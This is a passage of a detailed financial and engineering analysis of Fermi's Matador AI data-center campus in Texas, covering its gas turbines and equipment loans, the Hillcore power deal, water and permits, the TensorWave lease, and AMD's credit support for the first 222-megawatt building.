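Those machines are three Siemens SGT6-5000F turbines, which reached Houston in July 2026. AJ Bell's *Fermi receives first turbines for Texas AI power project* puts their output at up to 260 megawatts each, while Fermi's annual report gives about 240 at the site's elevation. One turbine could power all of TensorWave's first building, but if it tripped, the building would lose all power unless a second turbine of the same size was on standby. The smaller SGT-800s therefore suit the first lease phase better.

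In March, Fermi counted the three large turbines toward a target of nearly 2 gigawatts by the end of 2027. In August, Ortiz placed them in the program for 2028 and 2029, and the end-of-2027 figure fell to 640 megawatts. Fermi did not describe this as a delay. In the results release, Haas credited the turbines' arrival with "maintaining our speed-to-power advantage". The Spanish engineering company TSK had only started early design work for the turbines.

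Fermi paid for much of this equipment with three loans it arranged in February and March 2026. The largest is MUFG's $500 million non-recourse loan for the three large turbines.

CSG Investments, an affiliate of Beal Bank USA, agreed to lend $165 million for six more SGT-800 turbines. Converge Digest reports that Siemens will deliver them in pairs during 2028 and that each is rated at 57 megawatts. Together they would provide 342 megawatts, or about 300 at the site. The six SGT-800s already in Houston will almost certainly run first, although Converge Digest describes the new ones as the site's initial power backbone.

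The CSG loan is delayed-draw, so Fermi borrows in stages as payments to Siemens fall due and doesn't pay interest on the full amount from the start. CSG has a first lien on the turbines, which puts its claim to them ahead of other creditors' claims. The loan is also limited-recourse, which gives CSG some defined claims beyond the equipment.

The third lender, Keystone National Group, is providing $120 million for transformers, circuit breakers and other high-voltage equipment, with a possible increase of $100 million. This brings the three loans to $785 million, the total in Fermi's May results. Converge Digest reported more than $865 million of turbine financing, which seems to include most of Keystone's optional increase.

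These loans cover little of the work of turning crated turbines into a power plant, and they complicate the next round of borrowing. A bank that lends against the data center will want to be sure no other creditor can repossess the equipment that supplies its power. That equipment includes Keystone's transformers and breakers, so Fermi would probably have to repay Keystone or get the two lenders to agree on their rights.

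At the end of June, Fermi owed $520.1 million, $98.8 million more than three months earlier. It had $91.7 million in cash, which doesn't include proceeds from the July sale of convertible notes. Its accountants used a borrowing rate of 16.1 percent to value the university land lease at the end of 2025.

### The Hillcore agreement

Fermi had little cash, so it looked for another company to build the next large block of power. On 11 August 2026, the week of the TensorWave announcement, it disclosed a framework agreement with Hillcore Energy Capital, owned by the Canadian investment firm Hillcore Group and the industrial contractor JV Driver. Hillcore Energy Capital would build about 2.5 gigawatts of gas generation at Matador and about 100 megawatts of solar and battery capacity.

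The two companies call the arrangement build-own-operate-transfer. Hillcore would rent land from Fermi, then finance, build and run the plant. Fermi would buy the electricity for its tenants and pass on the fuel costs. After ten years, Fermi would have the option to buy the plant at its market value. The arrangement would let Fermi add capacity without borrowing, while Hillcore would bear the risk of delays and breakdowns.

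Fermi said construction of the first block, about 350 megawatts, would begin once the companies signed definitive agreements. First power was due within 24 months of the notice to proceed, the formal order to start work. Even if Fermi had given that order on the day of the announcement, first power would not have been due until August 2028, so the plant could not have helped TensorWave in 2027.

The timetable for the whole plant is harder to believe. Fermi expected the campus to reach 4.8 gigawatts within about 30 months, including 2.2 gigawatts of its own. If the first block takes 24 months, that leaves six months for the other 2.25 gigawatts. Hillcore would also add later blocks only when Fermi had signed tenants for them, and in August TensorWave was Fermi's only tenant.

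Paying for the plant could be difficult too. Robert Masson, Fermi's chief financial officer, told analysts that power projects typically cost $3 million to $4 million per megawatt. At that price, 2.6 gigawatts would cost between $7.8 billion and $10.4 billion. Hillcore Group manages a little over $6 billion, so most of the money would have to come from partners and lenders. Russell Negus, the president of Hillcore Energy Capital, called the project "immediately financeable" because of Fermi's customer demand. But his lenders would be relying on Fermi to pay for the power with money from its tenants.

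The companies also had to settle how long Fermi must buy power. In its August results, Fermi described a 20-year power purchase agreement but also said that each purchase term would match the tenant's lease. TensorWave's lease, for example, lasts 15 years. If the 20-year term applied, Fermi would have to find another user for the last five years of power or pay for electricity it could not resell.

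### Solar, batteries and reactors

Fermi expects to buy most of its solar power from outside developers and to turn down its gas turbines when the sun is out. This would save fuel, but the turbines would still have to be available after dark, and Fermi does not count on solar power to keep a data center running.

Batteries have a more important job, which is to smooth sudden swings in demand. When an AI model trains across thousands of chips, the chips tend to start and pause together, and a building's demand can rise or fall by many megawatts in under a second. The SGT6-5000F turbine, which Fermi promotes for its quick response, can raise its output by 40 megawatts a minute, so it would need two and a half minutes to match a jump of 100 megawatts. Batteries can supply the difference almost instantly and absorb power when demand drops. They can also carry the load briefly if a generator fails,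 while another one starts.

The reactors are planned for a much later stage. In June 2025, Fermi applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a combined license to build and operate four Westinghouse AP1000 reactors. The commission accepted the application for review that September, which meant only that it was complete enough to examine. In March 2026, the commission began its environmental review and chose Fermi for a pilot program in which the applicant prepares the environmental impact statement and the commission checks it.

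Fermi has also hired Hyundai Engineering & Construction for early design work and made an agreement with Doosan Enerbility to prepare for the large steel forgings. Fermi has no license, no construction financing and no firm orders for complete reactors.

In late 2025, Fermi aimed to start nuclear generation in 2032, according to Quartr's *Fermi (FRMI) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2025). The company estimates that each reactor will take five years to build after the license and the main equipment orders, so construction would have to start in 2027. Five years is optimistic, since the only two AP1000s operating in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, each took about ten. Fermi has also planned another 5 gigawatts of gas capacity that could replace the reactors if the nuclear plan fails.

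Fermi presents its nearest neighbor, the Pantex nuclear weapons plant, as an advantage for its nuclear plan. Pantex has about 4,600 workers who are used to nuclear safety and security rules, and government agencies have studied the surrounding land for decades. Fermi also expects the security around Pantex to appeal to tenants with federal contracts. But the NRC's siting rules require an applicant to assess hazards from nearby military and industrial sites, so Fermi will have to show that an accident at Pantex, which handles high explosives, would not endanger its reactors. These questions do not affect the first lease phase, which needs no nuclear power.

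### Air permits and gas supply

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality gave preliminary approval for about 6 gigawatts of gas generation in November 2025 and issued the final air permit in February 2026. An air permit limits the pollution a plant may release, such as nitrogen oxides, and requires the owner to monitor and report it. Fermi would need further approval to expand or modify the permitted plants.

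Six gigawatts is far more than Fermi could use soon. Its own turbines, including those on order and on lease, come to about 1.6 gigawatts in simple cycle, and Hillcore's gas plant would raise that to 4.1. Even so, on 27 March Fermi applied for a second permit covering another 5 gigawatts. Its long-term plan then included 11 gigawatts of gas and 4.4 gigawatts of nuclear power (Zuberi, 2026, *Fermi America to File Additional 5GW Clean Air Permit in Texas*). A second permit would let Fermi reach its original goal of 11 gigawatts without building any reactors. The application was still pending when Fermi reported its first-quarter results in May.

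If simple-cycle gas turbines supplied all 222 megawatts around the clock, they would release roughly 1 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. Combined-cycle operation would cut that to about 0.7 million. Both amounts are large, though gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal, and Fermi often calls its gas power clean or lower-carbon. If part of the supply came from the grid, some of the emissions would move to the utility's plants, and the total would depend on how the utility generates its power.

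The pipeline company Energy Transfer has agreed to supply gas for the first phase of the power program, eventually up to about 300,000 million Btu a day. At 10 million Btu per megawatt-hour, that would fuel about 1,250 megawatts of simple-cycle generation. TensorWave's building would use less than a fifth of that gas. The larger volumes depend on new pipeline connections and on Fermi giving Energy Transfer credit support, similar to what Fermi was seeking from TensorWave.

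### Water and the Ogallala Aquifer

In October 2025 the City of Amarillo approved selling the project up to 2.5 million gallons of water a day. Under a non-binding framework, that could rise to 10 million gallons a day as the campus grows. Fermi has laid about seven miles of water lines and built a 2-million-gallon tank, which holds enough for 19 hours at the approved maximum rate. In early 2026 it also signed a 30-year groundwater lease on 2,542 acres in Carson County, giving it a water source the city does not control.

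Both sources would draw on the Ogallala Aquifer, which lies under the site and supplies much of Amarillo's water. Fermi describes it to investors as one of the largest freshwater aquifers in the world, but its size is a poor guide to how long it will last, because farms and towns in the Texas Panhandle have pumped it for decades much faster than rain refills it. Over a year, 2.5 million gallons a day would cover about 2,800 acres of farmland with a foot of water. That is small compared with the region's irrigation, but it would add to the demand on a declining supply, and 10 million gallons a day would add four times as much.

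Fermi says its cooling systems will use 80 percent less water than traditional methods. A closed-loop system recirculates the same water instead of evaporating it in a cooling tower. Fermi has also signed an agreement with MVM EGI for hybrid cooling, which uses both air and water. The engineering is credible, but the 80 percent figure is hard to check without a baseline, and a campus many times larger could still use more water in total than a small one with ordinary cooling.

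Water demand should also be lowest at the start. Simple-cycle turbines need little water, whereas combined-cycle plants and reactors have to cool large amounts of steam. One AP1000 reactor with conventional cooling towers would typically evaporate more than 10 million gallons a day, the upper limit of the framework with Amarillo. To run four, Fermi would need to find far more water or rely heavily on air cooling.

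Local governments have so far helped the project. Besides the city's water sale, Carson County approved a ten-year property tax reduction for each phase. But Fermi warns investors that "organized opposition by politically connected stakeholders" could harm the project, and lists possible restrictions on water use as a separate risk.

Air cooling saves water but uses more electricity, because it needs large fans. It also works less well on hot days, when the gas turbines produce less power. The power for cooling TensorWave's building would come out of its 222 megawatts of total facility power, so if Fermi relied more on air cooling to protect the aquifer, TensorWave would have less power for its chips.

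## The TensorWave lease, August to September 2026

Fermi announced its lease with TensorWave on 10 August 2026, two days before its self-imposed 90-day deadline for signing a tenant. The lease was binding, but the companies had not closed it, and Fermi was still negotiating a guarantee with a company it did not name. Six weeks later those talks were continuing, and the two sides moved the closing to the end of October.

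### What the two companies signed

Fermi repeated most of the terms below in its second-quarter results, and Foley & Lardner confirmed them from the tenant's side.

| Term | August 2026 lease |
|---|---|
| Landlord | Fermi Campus 1 LLC |
| Tenant | TensorWave TEX1 LLC |
| First building | Turnkey, 222 MW of total facility power |
| First term | 15 years |
| Contracted revenue | About $6.5 billion |
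| Delivery | In stages from the second half of 2027 |
| Expansion rights | Two more data centers, for a total above 650 MW |
| Land for all three buildings | 330 acres |

On its 13 August earnings call, Fermi told analysts that it would build everything up to the chips, including switchgear, battery storage, chilled water and liquid cooling. TensorWave would supply the computers. This was an ambitious first project for a company that had never built a data center and had planned to offer powered shells. Fermi intended to hire an experienced contractor, which it did not name. It did not expect most later tenants to want a turnkey building.

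TensorWave was to start paying rent when the first part of the building was ready, around the end of September 2027, and to pay more as Fermi delivered the rest. A month's delay to the whole building would cost Fermi about $36 million in rent.

Fermi might also owe TensorWave compensation. Turnkey leases often give the tenant a rent credit for late delivery, and sometimes a right to cancel after a long delay. When an analyst asked what Fermi could be liable for, Anna Bofa, the chief commercial officer, talked about choosing a contractor who could meet the schedule but didn't give a figure.

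The expansion rights may be worth a good deal to TensorWave, because large blocks of power are scarce and it could wait to see whether customers appeared before taking more. Bofa told analysts that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, might get space at Matador sooner through TensorWave than by leasing from Fermi directly. That would make TensorWave a middleman for Fermi's most creditworthy customers. It is unclear how long TensorWave could hold the rights. Asked when they expired, Bofa replied that "it does not expire", but she immediately went on to discuss the guarantee and may have meant that instead.

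The first building would use about 2 percent of the 11 gigawatts Fermi originally planned, or 1.3 percent of the later figure of 17 gigawatts. With both expansions, TensorWave would use about 6 percent of the original plan. Fermi would need roughly 50 leases the size of the first to fill an 11-gigawatt campus, or somewhat fewer if it kept some generators in reserve.

### The rent and the electricity

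Landlords usually quote data center rents in dollars per kilowatt per month. On that basis, TensorWave's average payment of $433 million a year for 222,000 kilowatts is about $163.

Many landlords count only the power that reaches the computers, which makes the same rent higher per kilowatt. At a power usage effectiveness of 1.3, about 171 megawatts would reach the computers and the rent would be $211 per kilowatt. ServerNews gives all 222 megawatts as computing power, which would make Matador look about a quarter cheaper than it was, but Bofa described the 222 megawatts on the call as "gross power".

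The $6.5 billion most likely consists of TensorWave's base rent and fixed power charge, without its variable energy charge, because nobody can know the price of gas over 15 years. The fixed charge would help pay for the power plant whether or not TensorWave used it fully. The variable charge would rise and fall with fuel costs, and Fermi planned to pass all of it on to the tenant. When Paul Golding, an analyst at Macquarie, asked what made up the $6.5 billion, Fermi's executives described the three charges but didn't say which ones the total included.

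TensorWave would also pay for fuel. Simple-cycle turbines powering the building at full load would burn about 19.4 trillion Btu of gas a year, which would cost TensorWave $58 million at an assumed price of $3 per million Btu. Each $1 increase in that price would add about $19 million a year to its bill. Robert Masson, the chief financial officer, said Fermi therefore had no reason to hedge against fuel prices. But a sharp rise in gas prices would still expose Fermi to some risk by making it harder for TensorWave to pay the rent.

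CoreWeave's leases at a campus in Ellendale, North Dakota, are a rough comparison. In 2025 the landlord, Applied Digital, put them at about $11 billion over roughly 15 years for 400 megawatts of computing power. That is $153 per kilowatt per month, with electricity charged separately, compared with $211 at Matador on the same basis. The difference would bring Fermi about $119 million a year. At Masson's $3 million to $4 million per megawatt, power plants for this building would cost $670 million to $890 million, so $119 million a year is a plausible fixed charge for them. The rent looks high but reasonable, though the comparison depends on the assumed ratio of 1.3.

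An average also doesn't show how the rent changes over time, and many long leases raise it every year. If TensorWave's rent rose by 3 percent a year and still totaled $6.5 billion, it would start at about $350 million and end at about $529 million. Fermi would then collect the least rent in the early years, when it was also most likely to have trouble with a new building.

### Could the rent pay for the building?

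Masson declined to give a total cost for the project but said it would fall within normal market ranges. He put the range for a turnkey data center at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, excluding the power plant. For 222 megawatts, the data center and power plant together come to between $2.9 billion and $3.6 billion.

Fermi held $91.7 million in cash, including restricted cash, at the end of June. It reported that the July convertible notes brought in another $382 million after the cost of the capped call. The total of $474 million would cover 13 to 16 percent of the project's cost if Fermi spent it on nothing else.

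How much of the rest Fermi could borrow depended on the interest rate. The table shows this for a loan repaid in 15 equal yearly payments. The last column assumes that lenders want the rent to be 1.3 times the loan payments, a common kind of safety margin.

| Interest rate | If all the rent went to lenders | With a margin of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $3.9 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 9% | $3.5 billion | $2.7 billion |
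| 12.3% | $2.9 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 16.9% | $2.3 billion | $1.8 billion |

The last two rates are the lowest and highest on Fermi's equipment loans. At 12.3 percent, Fermi would be $0.7 billion to $1.3 billion short, which is more than all its cash. At 7 percent, the loan would cover all of the lower budget but fall about $500 million short of the higher one. The real gap could be smaller, because Fermi had already bought some of the generators. Builders also often quote data center costs per megawatt of computing power, and on that basis the total would be at least $500 million lower. Even so, Fermi could build much more easily at the rates a highly rated company's guarantee might bring.

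Analysts also asked how much profit the lease would yield. Stephen Gengaro of Stifel recalled an earlier expectation of $700 million to $900 million a year for each gigawatt, before interest, tax and depreciation. For 222 megawatts, that would be $155 million to $200 million a year. Masson would not confirm the estimate, saying only that profits should resemble those on other announced deals and that the lease had a "modified net structure". In a net lease, the tenant pays running costs such as property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. In a modified net lease, the landlord and tenant share those costs. If Fermi paid a large share of them, it would have less than $433 million a year for its lenders.

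### How many chips would fit

Foley & Lardner expected the finished building to hold "tens of thousands" of next-generation AMD Instinct chips. The power supply is consistent with that.

A building opening in late 2027 would most likely use the MI455X chip, which AMD sells in a rack of 72 called Helios. Each rack might draw between 150 and 250 kilowatts, including its processors, memory and networking. With 171 megawatts for computing, the building could run 1,140 racks, or about 82,000 chips, at 150 kilowatts per rack. It could run 684 racks, or about 49,000 chips, at 250 kilowatts, and about 62,000 chips at 200 kilowatts.

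These estimates assume that every available watt goes to full racks. Operators leave some power unused for safety and need some for storage and other equipment, so the real numbers would probably be lower. A later chip that used more power would lower them further.

With 62,000 chips, TensorWave's average rent would come to about 80 cents per chip for every hour of the year. If customers used the chips 70 percent of the time, TensorWave would have to earn $1.15 per chip for each hour sold to cover the rent. It would also have to pay for fuel, staff and the chips themselves. Even at $30,000 each, the chips would cost nearly $1.9 billion.

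### TensorWave's ability to pay

TensorWave had raised $350 million in June 2026, at a reported valuation of $1.55 billion. According to *AMD's Instinct MI355X Snags a $350 Million Customer as TensorWave Doubles Down* (Mujtaba, 2026), the company planned to spend the money on AMD hardware. It was therefore not a reserve for rent, and it would have bought less than a fifth of the chips for Matador.

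The rent promised under the lease totaled more than four times TensorWave's valuation. Discounted at 7 percent a year to the day rent began, it was worth about $3.9 billion, or two and a half times the valuation. AMD's stake in TensorWave did not by itself make AMD liable for the rent. A shareholder can lose its investment, but it does not owe the company's rent unless it separately agrees to pay.

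TensorWave's existing business was also too small to cover the rent. If each chip needed 2 kilowatts and the computers received all 35 megawatts of the capacity that Nexithon Technologies reported for November, TensorWave would have 17,500 chips. Renting out all of them around the clock at $2.50 an hour would bring in $383 million a year, less than the average annual rent at Matador. Its actual revenue was probably well below that, since no cloud company rents out every chip all the time.

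TensorWave would have had new income from Matador and a strong reason to pay Fermi before its other creditors, because chips worth nearly $2 billion would earn nothing without the building's power. But in August 2026, a lender had no public customer contract showing where that income would come from. TensorWave did not announce its large OpenAI contract until November.

On the call, Bofa said Fermi chose TensorWave from about a dozen prospective customers and partners because it made decisions quickly, needed power when Fermi expected to have it, and had ties to both chipmakers and large users of AI. These were sensible reasons for a landlord that had gone eight months without a tenant, but they would not assure a bank that TensorWave could pay for 15 years. Bofa acknowledged that an investment-grade guarantee was "a key part" of reducing the risk.

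### A binding lease that had not closed

Companies often sign a contract before they close it. When they sign, they agree on the terms and on any conditions they must meet before the contract takes full effect, and they close once they have met those conditions. In between, the contract can still be binding, which means neither side may simply change its mind or demand a different rent.

This is a stronger commitment than the letter of intent Fermi had signed with its lost first tenant, who could leave without owing rent, but a weaker one than a lease in full effect. Such contracts usually set a final date for closing. If the conditions remain unmet after that date, either side may leave without paying damages, provided it did not cause the failure. Some contracts also let one side waive a condition that exists for its benefit. Gengaro had asked about the contract's risks, but Fermi's executives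 did not list the closing conditions on the August call or explain when each side could leave.

The guarantee was almost certainly one of the conditions, or at least something the two companies would not close without. On 13 August, Fermi expected to complete it and name the guarantor "in the coming days". Marius Haas, the chairman, described the guarantor as a leading provider of IT infrastructure, and Bofa said the arrangement was "lined up and ready to go". Fermi was more cautious in that day's results release, where its standard list of risks included its ability to secure creditworthy counterparties.

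Bofa also gave two descriptions of the guarantee that do not quite match. She said in her prepared remarks that it supported "certain obligations under the lease", but later, answering a question, said it "fully guarantees that full 15 years". Both could be true if the guarantor covered some of TensorWave's payments for the whole term. The difference is large for a lender, since a guarantee of half the rent, for example, would cover only about $217 million a year.

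On 22 September, 40 days after the call, Fermi announced that it and TensorWave had amended the lease to move the closing to 31 October, with the guarantee still under discussion. Fermi presented the amendment as a sign of both parties' commitment. That is partly fair, since TensorWave had to agree to the new date and might otherwise have been able to leave. But Fermi had announced its first customer before settling the guarantee it needed to finance the building, possibly because of the deadline it had set itself in May.

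The extension used up time that Fermi needed. Closing on 31 October would leave 11 months to finance and build the first part of the data center before rent was due to start. It would also leave two months before 31 December, when Fermi needed the university's notice to proceed and Keystone could demand early repayment if there was no approved customer agreement. Fermi had disclosed both deadlines to investors, so a prospective guarantor could see that Fermi had more to lose from a long negotiation than the guarantor did.

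## AMD's credit support agreement, October 2026

On 13 October 2026, Fermi announced that AMD had agreed to provide credit support for the 222-megawatt first lease phase. Fermi had said in August that it would name a guarantor within days, but it took two months, leaving only 18 days before the TensorWave lease was due to close. Fermi called the agreement a key milestone toward project financing, according to *Fermi America*, the campus's page in Baxtel's data center directory.

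Fermi and AMD also signed a framework for expanding the project to about 650 megawatts. ServerNews describes this as a separate agreement, and it probably committed AMD to much less than the credit support agreement did.

### Which agreement bound AMD

AMD promised to back payments in the credit support agreement, which covers only the first building. For the second and third phases, ServerNews reports only that a framework agreement sets the parameters of cooperation. Framework agreements usually record how two companies intend to work together and leave major financial commitments to later contracts. Some clauses can be binding, such as a duty to negotiate with each other first, but neither company can normally force the other to sign a later contract. Based on ServerNews's description, AMD could still decide whether to back either phase.

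At the first building's rent per megawatt, the other 428 megawatts would bring in another $12.5 billion over 15 years. Fermi would therefore have had a strong reason to announce it plainly if AMD had already agreed to guarantee all three buildings.

In August, before the framework was in place, Fermi's chief commercial officer, Anna Bofa, told analysts that Fermi was working with both the guarantor and TensorWave, and with possible hyperscale customers, to bring the later buildings forward. Her remarks appear in the call transcript, *Fermi Inc. Common Stock* (2026). Jacobo Ortiz Blanes, the chief operating officer, added that the timing would depend on when Fermi could deliver power. TensorWave held the expansion rights, so Fermi and AMD would presumably have needed its cooperation to put another company in those buildings.

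The credit support agreement depended on a lease that had not closed. Baxtel says the lease was still not in effect in November 2026, the month Fermi terminated it. If AMD guaranteed TensorWave's rent, it therefore never had to cover a payment.

### Whose payments AMD backed

ServerNews writes that AMD would back Fermi's obligations, but this is its own explanation of credit support, and it quotes no term of the agreement. Remarks on the August call suggest that AMD would back TensorWave's obligations instead.

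Bofa's phrase "certain obligations under the lease" could refer to the tenant's obligations or the landlord's. But on the same call, Mizuho analyst Jyoti Yadav asked whether the "TensorWave IG [investment-grade] backstop" would last the full 15 years, and Bofa said it would. That was the length of TensorWave's lease, and Fermi did not yet have a construction loan for anyone to guarantee.

Fermi did not name the guarantor in August, which leaves a gap in this evidence. AMD was the obvious candidate because it supplied TensorWave's chips and owned part of the company. But even if Fermi meant AMD, the two sides negotiated for another two months and could have changed the amount or length of the guarantee. A bank would have needed the signed agreement before lending based on Bofa's description.

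### The terms a lender would need

ServerNews gives none of the terms in the table below. Fermi's August statements offer some evidence about what it expected to sign.

| Term | Evidence from August | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on AMD's payments | None | AMD might owe all the rent or only a fixed sum |
| Payments covered | "Certain obligations under the lease" | AMD might cover the base rent but not the power charges |
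| Start date | None; rent was to start in late 2027 | Lenders would pay out most of the loan before then |
| End date | The full 15 years | The promise might end early if TensorWave earned a high credit rating |
| Conditions | None | AMD might owe nothing unless Fermi met construction or financing targets |
| Right to take over the lease | None | AMD could use the building instead of paying for an empty one |
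| Lender's rights | None | The lender might have to rely on Fermi to make the claim |
| AMD entity that signed | None | A subsidiary might have far less money than the parent |
| What AMD gets in return | None | AMD might receive a fee, shares or promised chip orders |

The cap would probably matter most to a lender. AMD could owe up to $6.5 billion without a cap, but no more than $867 million if the cap were two years' average rent. With that cap, a lender would have to judge whether Fermi could find another tenant before the money ran out.

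US accounting rules generally require a guarantor to disclose the most it might have to pay, if the amount is material. AMD's accounts would therefore be better evidence of a cap than what Fermi told analysts.

AMD's reward is just as unclear. ServerNews cites AMD's interest in having thousands of its chips at the site, but AMD may also have asked for a yearly fee or security over TensorWave's equipment.

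### If TensorWave stopped paying

Suppose the building had opened on time and TensorWave had stopped paying after five years, in late 2032. The steps below follow common practice in commercial leases, but AMD's agreement may have differed.

If TensorWave missed a payment, Fermi's subsidiary, as landlord, would first send it a notice. TensorWave would usually then have a few days or weeks to pay before it was in default. Fermi would still owe its regular loan payments, and lenders often require a borrower to hold several months of payments in reserve for this situation.

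If TensorWave still did not pay, the landlord or its lender would send AMD a written demand. AMD would then owe the missed rent, up to any cap, and later rent as it came due. Some guarantees also let the landlord end the lease and demand much of the future rent at once.

AMD could pay the rent each month while TensorWave tried to recover. If AMD had negotiated a right to take over the lease, it could also become the tenant and run the data center itself, or sublet it to another cloud company. That would probably suit AMD better than paying rent on a building it couldn't use. But the chips inside would belong to TensorWave, and any bank that had lent against them could seize them. AMD could also try to get its payments back from TensorWave, though it would probably rank behind those banks.

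If TensorWave went bankrupt, it could abandon the lease, and US bankruptcy law would limit the landlord's claim for future rent. The limit is one year's rent or 15 percent of the remaining lease, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of three years' rent. With ten years left, the limit would be 18 months' rent, or about $650 million, and the landlord would have to share TensorWave's remaining assets with other creditors. Courts have mostly held that this limit does not protect a solvent guarantor, so AMD could owe several times as much as the landlord could claim from TensorWave.

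Texas law would also require the landlord to look for a new tenant if the original tenant abandoned the property, and a lease cannot waive this duty. Any rent from the new tenant would reduce what AMD owed.

After five years of level rent, two thirds of the $6.5 billion, or about $4.3 billion, would remain. If the rent rose by 3 percent a year and still totaled $6.5 billion, $4.6 billion would remain, because more of the rent would fall in the later years. The table assumes level rent and shows how much AMD's cost would depend on the next tenant.

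| What happens after year 5 | AMD's total cost |
|---|---|
| No new tenant, no cap | $4.3 billion |
| New tenant after one year, at 70% of the old rent | $1.6 billion |
| New tenant after one year, at the old rent | $433 million |
| No new tenant, cap of two years' rent | $867 million |

The cheapest outcome is also one of the less likely, because TensorWave would be most likely to fail when demand for its chips was weak, and other cloud companies would then have little reason to pay the old rent. The first chips would also be near the end of their useful life by late 2032, so a new tenant would probably have to buy its own.

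### How much more Fermi could borrow

Besides lowering the interest rate, a guarantee may persuade a lender to accept a smaller margin between the project's income and its loan payments. With that margin included, the largest loan is:

Loan = (I ÷ m) × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

Here I is the project's yearly income after running costs, m is how many times that income must cover the loan payments, r is the interest rate and n is the number of years.

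Suppose the building earns $300 million a year after costs and the loan lasts 15 years. If the lender charges 6.5 percent interest with AMD's guarantee and requires income to be 1.3 times the payments, Fermi could pay $231 million a year and borrow about $2.17 billion. If the lender charges 10 percent without a guarantee and requires income to be 1.6 times the payments, Fermi could pay $188 million a year and borrow about $1.43 billion. No lender has published an offer to Fermi on either set of terms.

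The guarantee adds about $740 million to the loan in this example. The next table separates the effect of the interest rate from the effect of the margin.

| Interest rate | Income 1.6 times payments | Income 1.3 times payments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.43 billion | $1.76 billion |
| 6.5% | $1.76 billion | $2.17 billion |

Either change alone adds about $330 million. If AMD's promise had a low cap or many conditions, the lender might still insist on the wider margin, in which case a low interest rate would bring Fermi only part of the benefit.

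The 6.5 percent rate may be optimistic. Cape Fear Advisors lists AI hardware debt that closed in 2026 at 7 percent on Meta's contract and 8.28 percent on SpaceX's credit. With the 1.3 margin, those rates would support loans of $2.10 billion and $1.94 billion. The 10 percent rate for Fermi on its own may also be optimistic, since its equipment loans cost at least 12.3 percent. At that rate and a 1.6 margin, Fermi could borrow only $1.26 billion. The guarantee would still add roughly $700 million or more in borrowing.

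How much Fermi can borrow depends as much on the assumed income as on the guarantee. In August, Stephen Gengaro of Stifel recalled an estimate that implied at most $200 million a year for 222 megawatts, though it may have been based on a simpler building than TensorWave's. At $200 million a year, Fermi could borrow $1.45 billion with the guarantee, almost the same as the $1.43 billion it could borrow without the guarantee at $300 million a year.

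These figures also give a rough upper limit on the yearly fee AMD could charge for the guarantee without wiping out Fermi's interest saving. On a $1.43 billion loan, cutting the rate from 10 to 6.5 percent would save about $50 million in the first year. If AMD charged more than that, Fermi would gain only from the wider choice of lenders and the larger loan.

A cheaper loan would not have made the building profitable. The building and its power plant would cost roughly $2.9 billion to $3.6 billion. An income of $300 million a year for 15 years would return about 3 to 6 percent a year on that cost, less than the loan's interest rate. Fermi's shareholders would profit only if the building and generators kept much of their value after the lease, or if the income exceeded $300 million a year.

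### Risks that stayed with Fermi

Until the building was ready, lenders would still depend mainly on Fermi and its contractors. The table gives rough costs for some possible problems, based on the $2.17 billion loan and the average rent.

| Problem | Who would probably pay | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| TensorWave misses rent on a finished building | AMD, up to any cap | $36 million a month |
| The whole building opens six months late | Fermi | $217 million in rent, plus $71 million in interest |
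| Construction costs run 10% over budget | Fermi | $289 million to $355 million |
| Fermi can supply only 200 MW | Fermi | $43 million a year, if rent falls in proportion |

A 10 percent overrun would use up well over half of the $474 million that Fermi had after its July notes sale, including its cash at the end of June. Before paying out a construction loan, a lender would normally want protection against an overrun, such as a fixed-price building contract, a bond that pays if the contractor fails, or a requirement that Fermi spend its own money first.

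Nicholas Amicucci of Evercore ISI asked in August why Fermi was confident that it could build a turnkey data center. Bofa pointed to the contractor that Fermi planned to hire, and Marius Haas, the chairman, said the first project would give Fermi experience for later ones. A good contractor could make up for much of Fermi's inexperience, but a company guaranteeing TensorWave's rent would not normally also guarantee that the contractor would finish.

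A power shortfall could also weaken the guarantee after the building opened. If Fermi failed to supply the promised electricity, TensorWave might be entitled to withhold some of the rent, and AMD could then argue that it owed no more than TensorWave did. Lenders often ask a guarantor to waive such defenses, so that it must pay first and dispute the amount later. Without that waiver, a power failure could reduce Fermi's rent and delay AMD's payments at the same time.

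It is less clear who would have borne the loss if TensorWave had failed during construction. A broad guarantee might have required AMD to compensate the landlord for the lost lease, but one covering only rent already due would have paid nothing. In that case, Fermi would have had to find another tenant for a half-finished building designed around AMD's chips while lenders were already waiting to be repaid.

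Nothing in the August statements suggests that Fermi had obtained a promise from AMD to pay rent from a fixed date even if the building was not ready. Such a promise would also have covered late construction, but it would have been unusually generous to a landlord that had never built a data center.

### Why investors welcomed the agreement

Fermi's shares rose 14.46 percent on the announcement, according to Holloway. They closed at $3.16 the next day, ServerNews reports. At that price, the company's roughly 638 million shares were worth about $2 billion, and a 14 percent rise was worth about $250 million.

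The rise recovered only a small part of what shareholders had lost. The shares had sold for $21 in the public offering a year earlier, and for $7.32 in July, when Fermi priced its convertible notes. They had fallen by more than half since July, even though Fermi signed its first binding lease in August. Investors may have had several reasons to sell, but the delay in naming a guarantor can't have reassured them.

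Fermi could reasonably argue that the agreement removed a large obstacle. It already had land, an air permit, access to water and most of the generating equipment for the first building. Ortiz had told analysts that construction would start as soon as project financing was in place, and Bofa had called the guarantee exactly what Fermi needed to seek that financing.

A guarantee could not as easily resolve the questions analysts had raised in August about cost. John Hodulik of UBS had asked for the total cost of the first phase, and Fermi had declined to give one, quoting market prices instead. At those prices, even a $2.17 billion loan would have left Fermi $700 million to $1.4 billion short, before counting its cash and the generators it had already bought. To raise that much by selling shares at $3.16, Fermi would have had to issue 227 million to 437 million new shares, or 36 to 69 percent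 of the existing total. With the smaller loan of $1.43 billion, it would have had to issue 462 million to 673 million, and at the upper end the new shareholders would have owned more than half of the company.

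## Why AMD backs the companies that use its chips, 2025 to 2026

A company can't earn money from AI chips until it has a building with enough power to run them, and by 2026 such buildings were scarce. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* describes AI developers spending heavily to secure hardware and sites. AMD could help reserve 222 megawatts at Matador for its Instinct chips by backing the lease, without paying anything at first.

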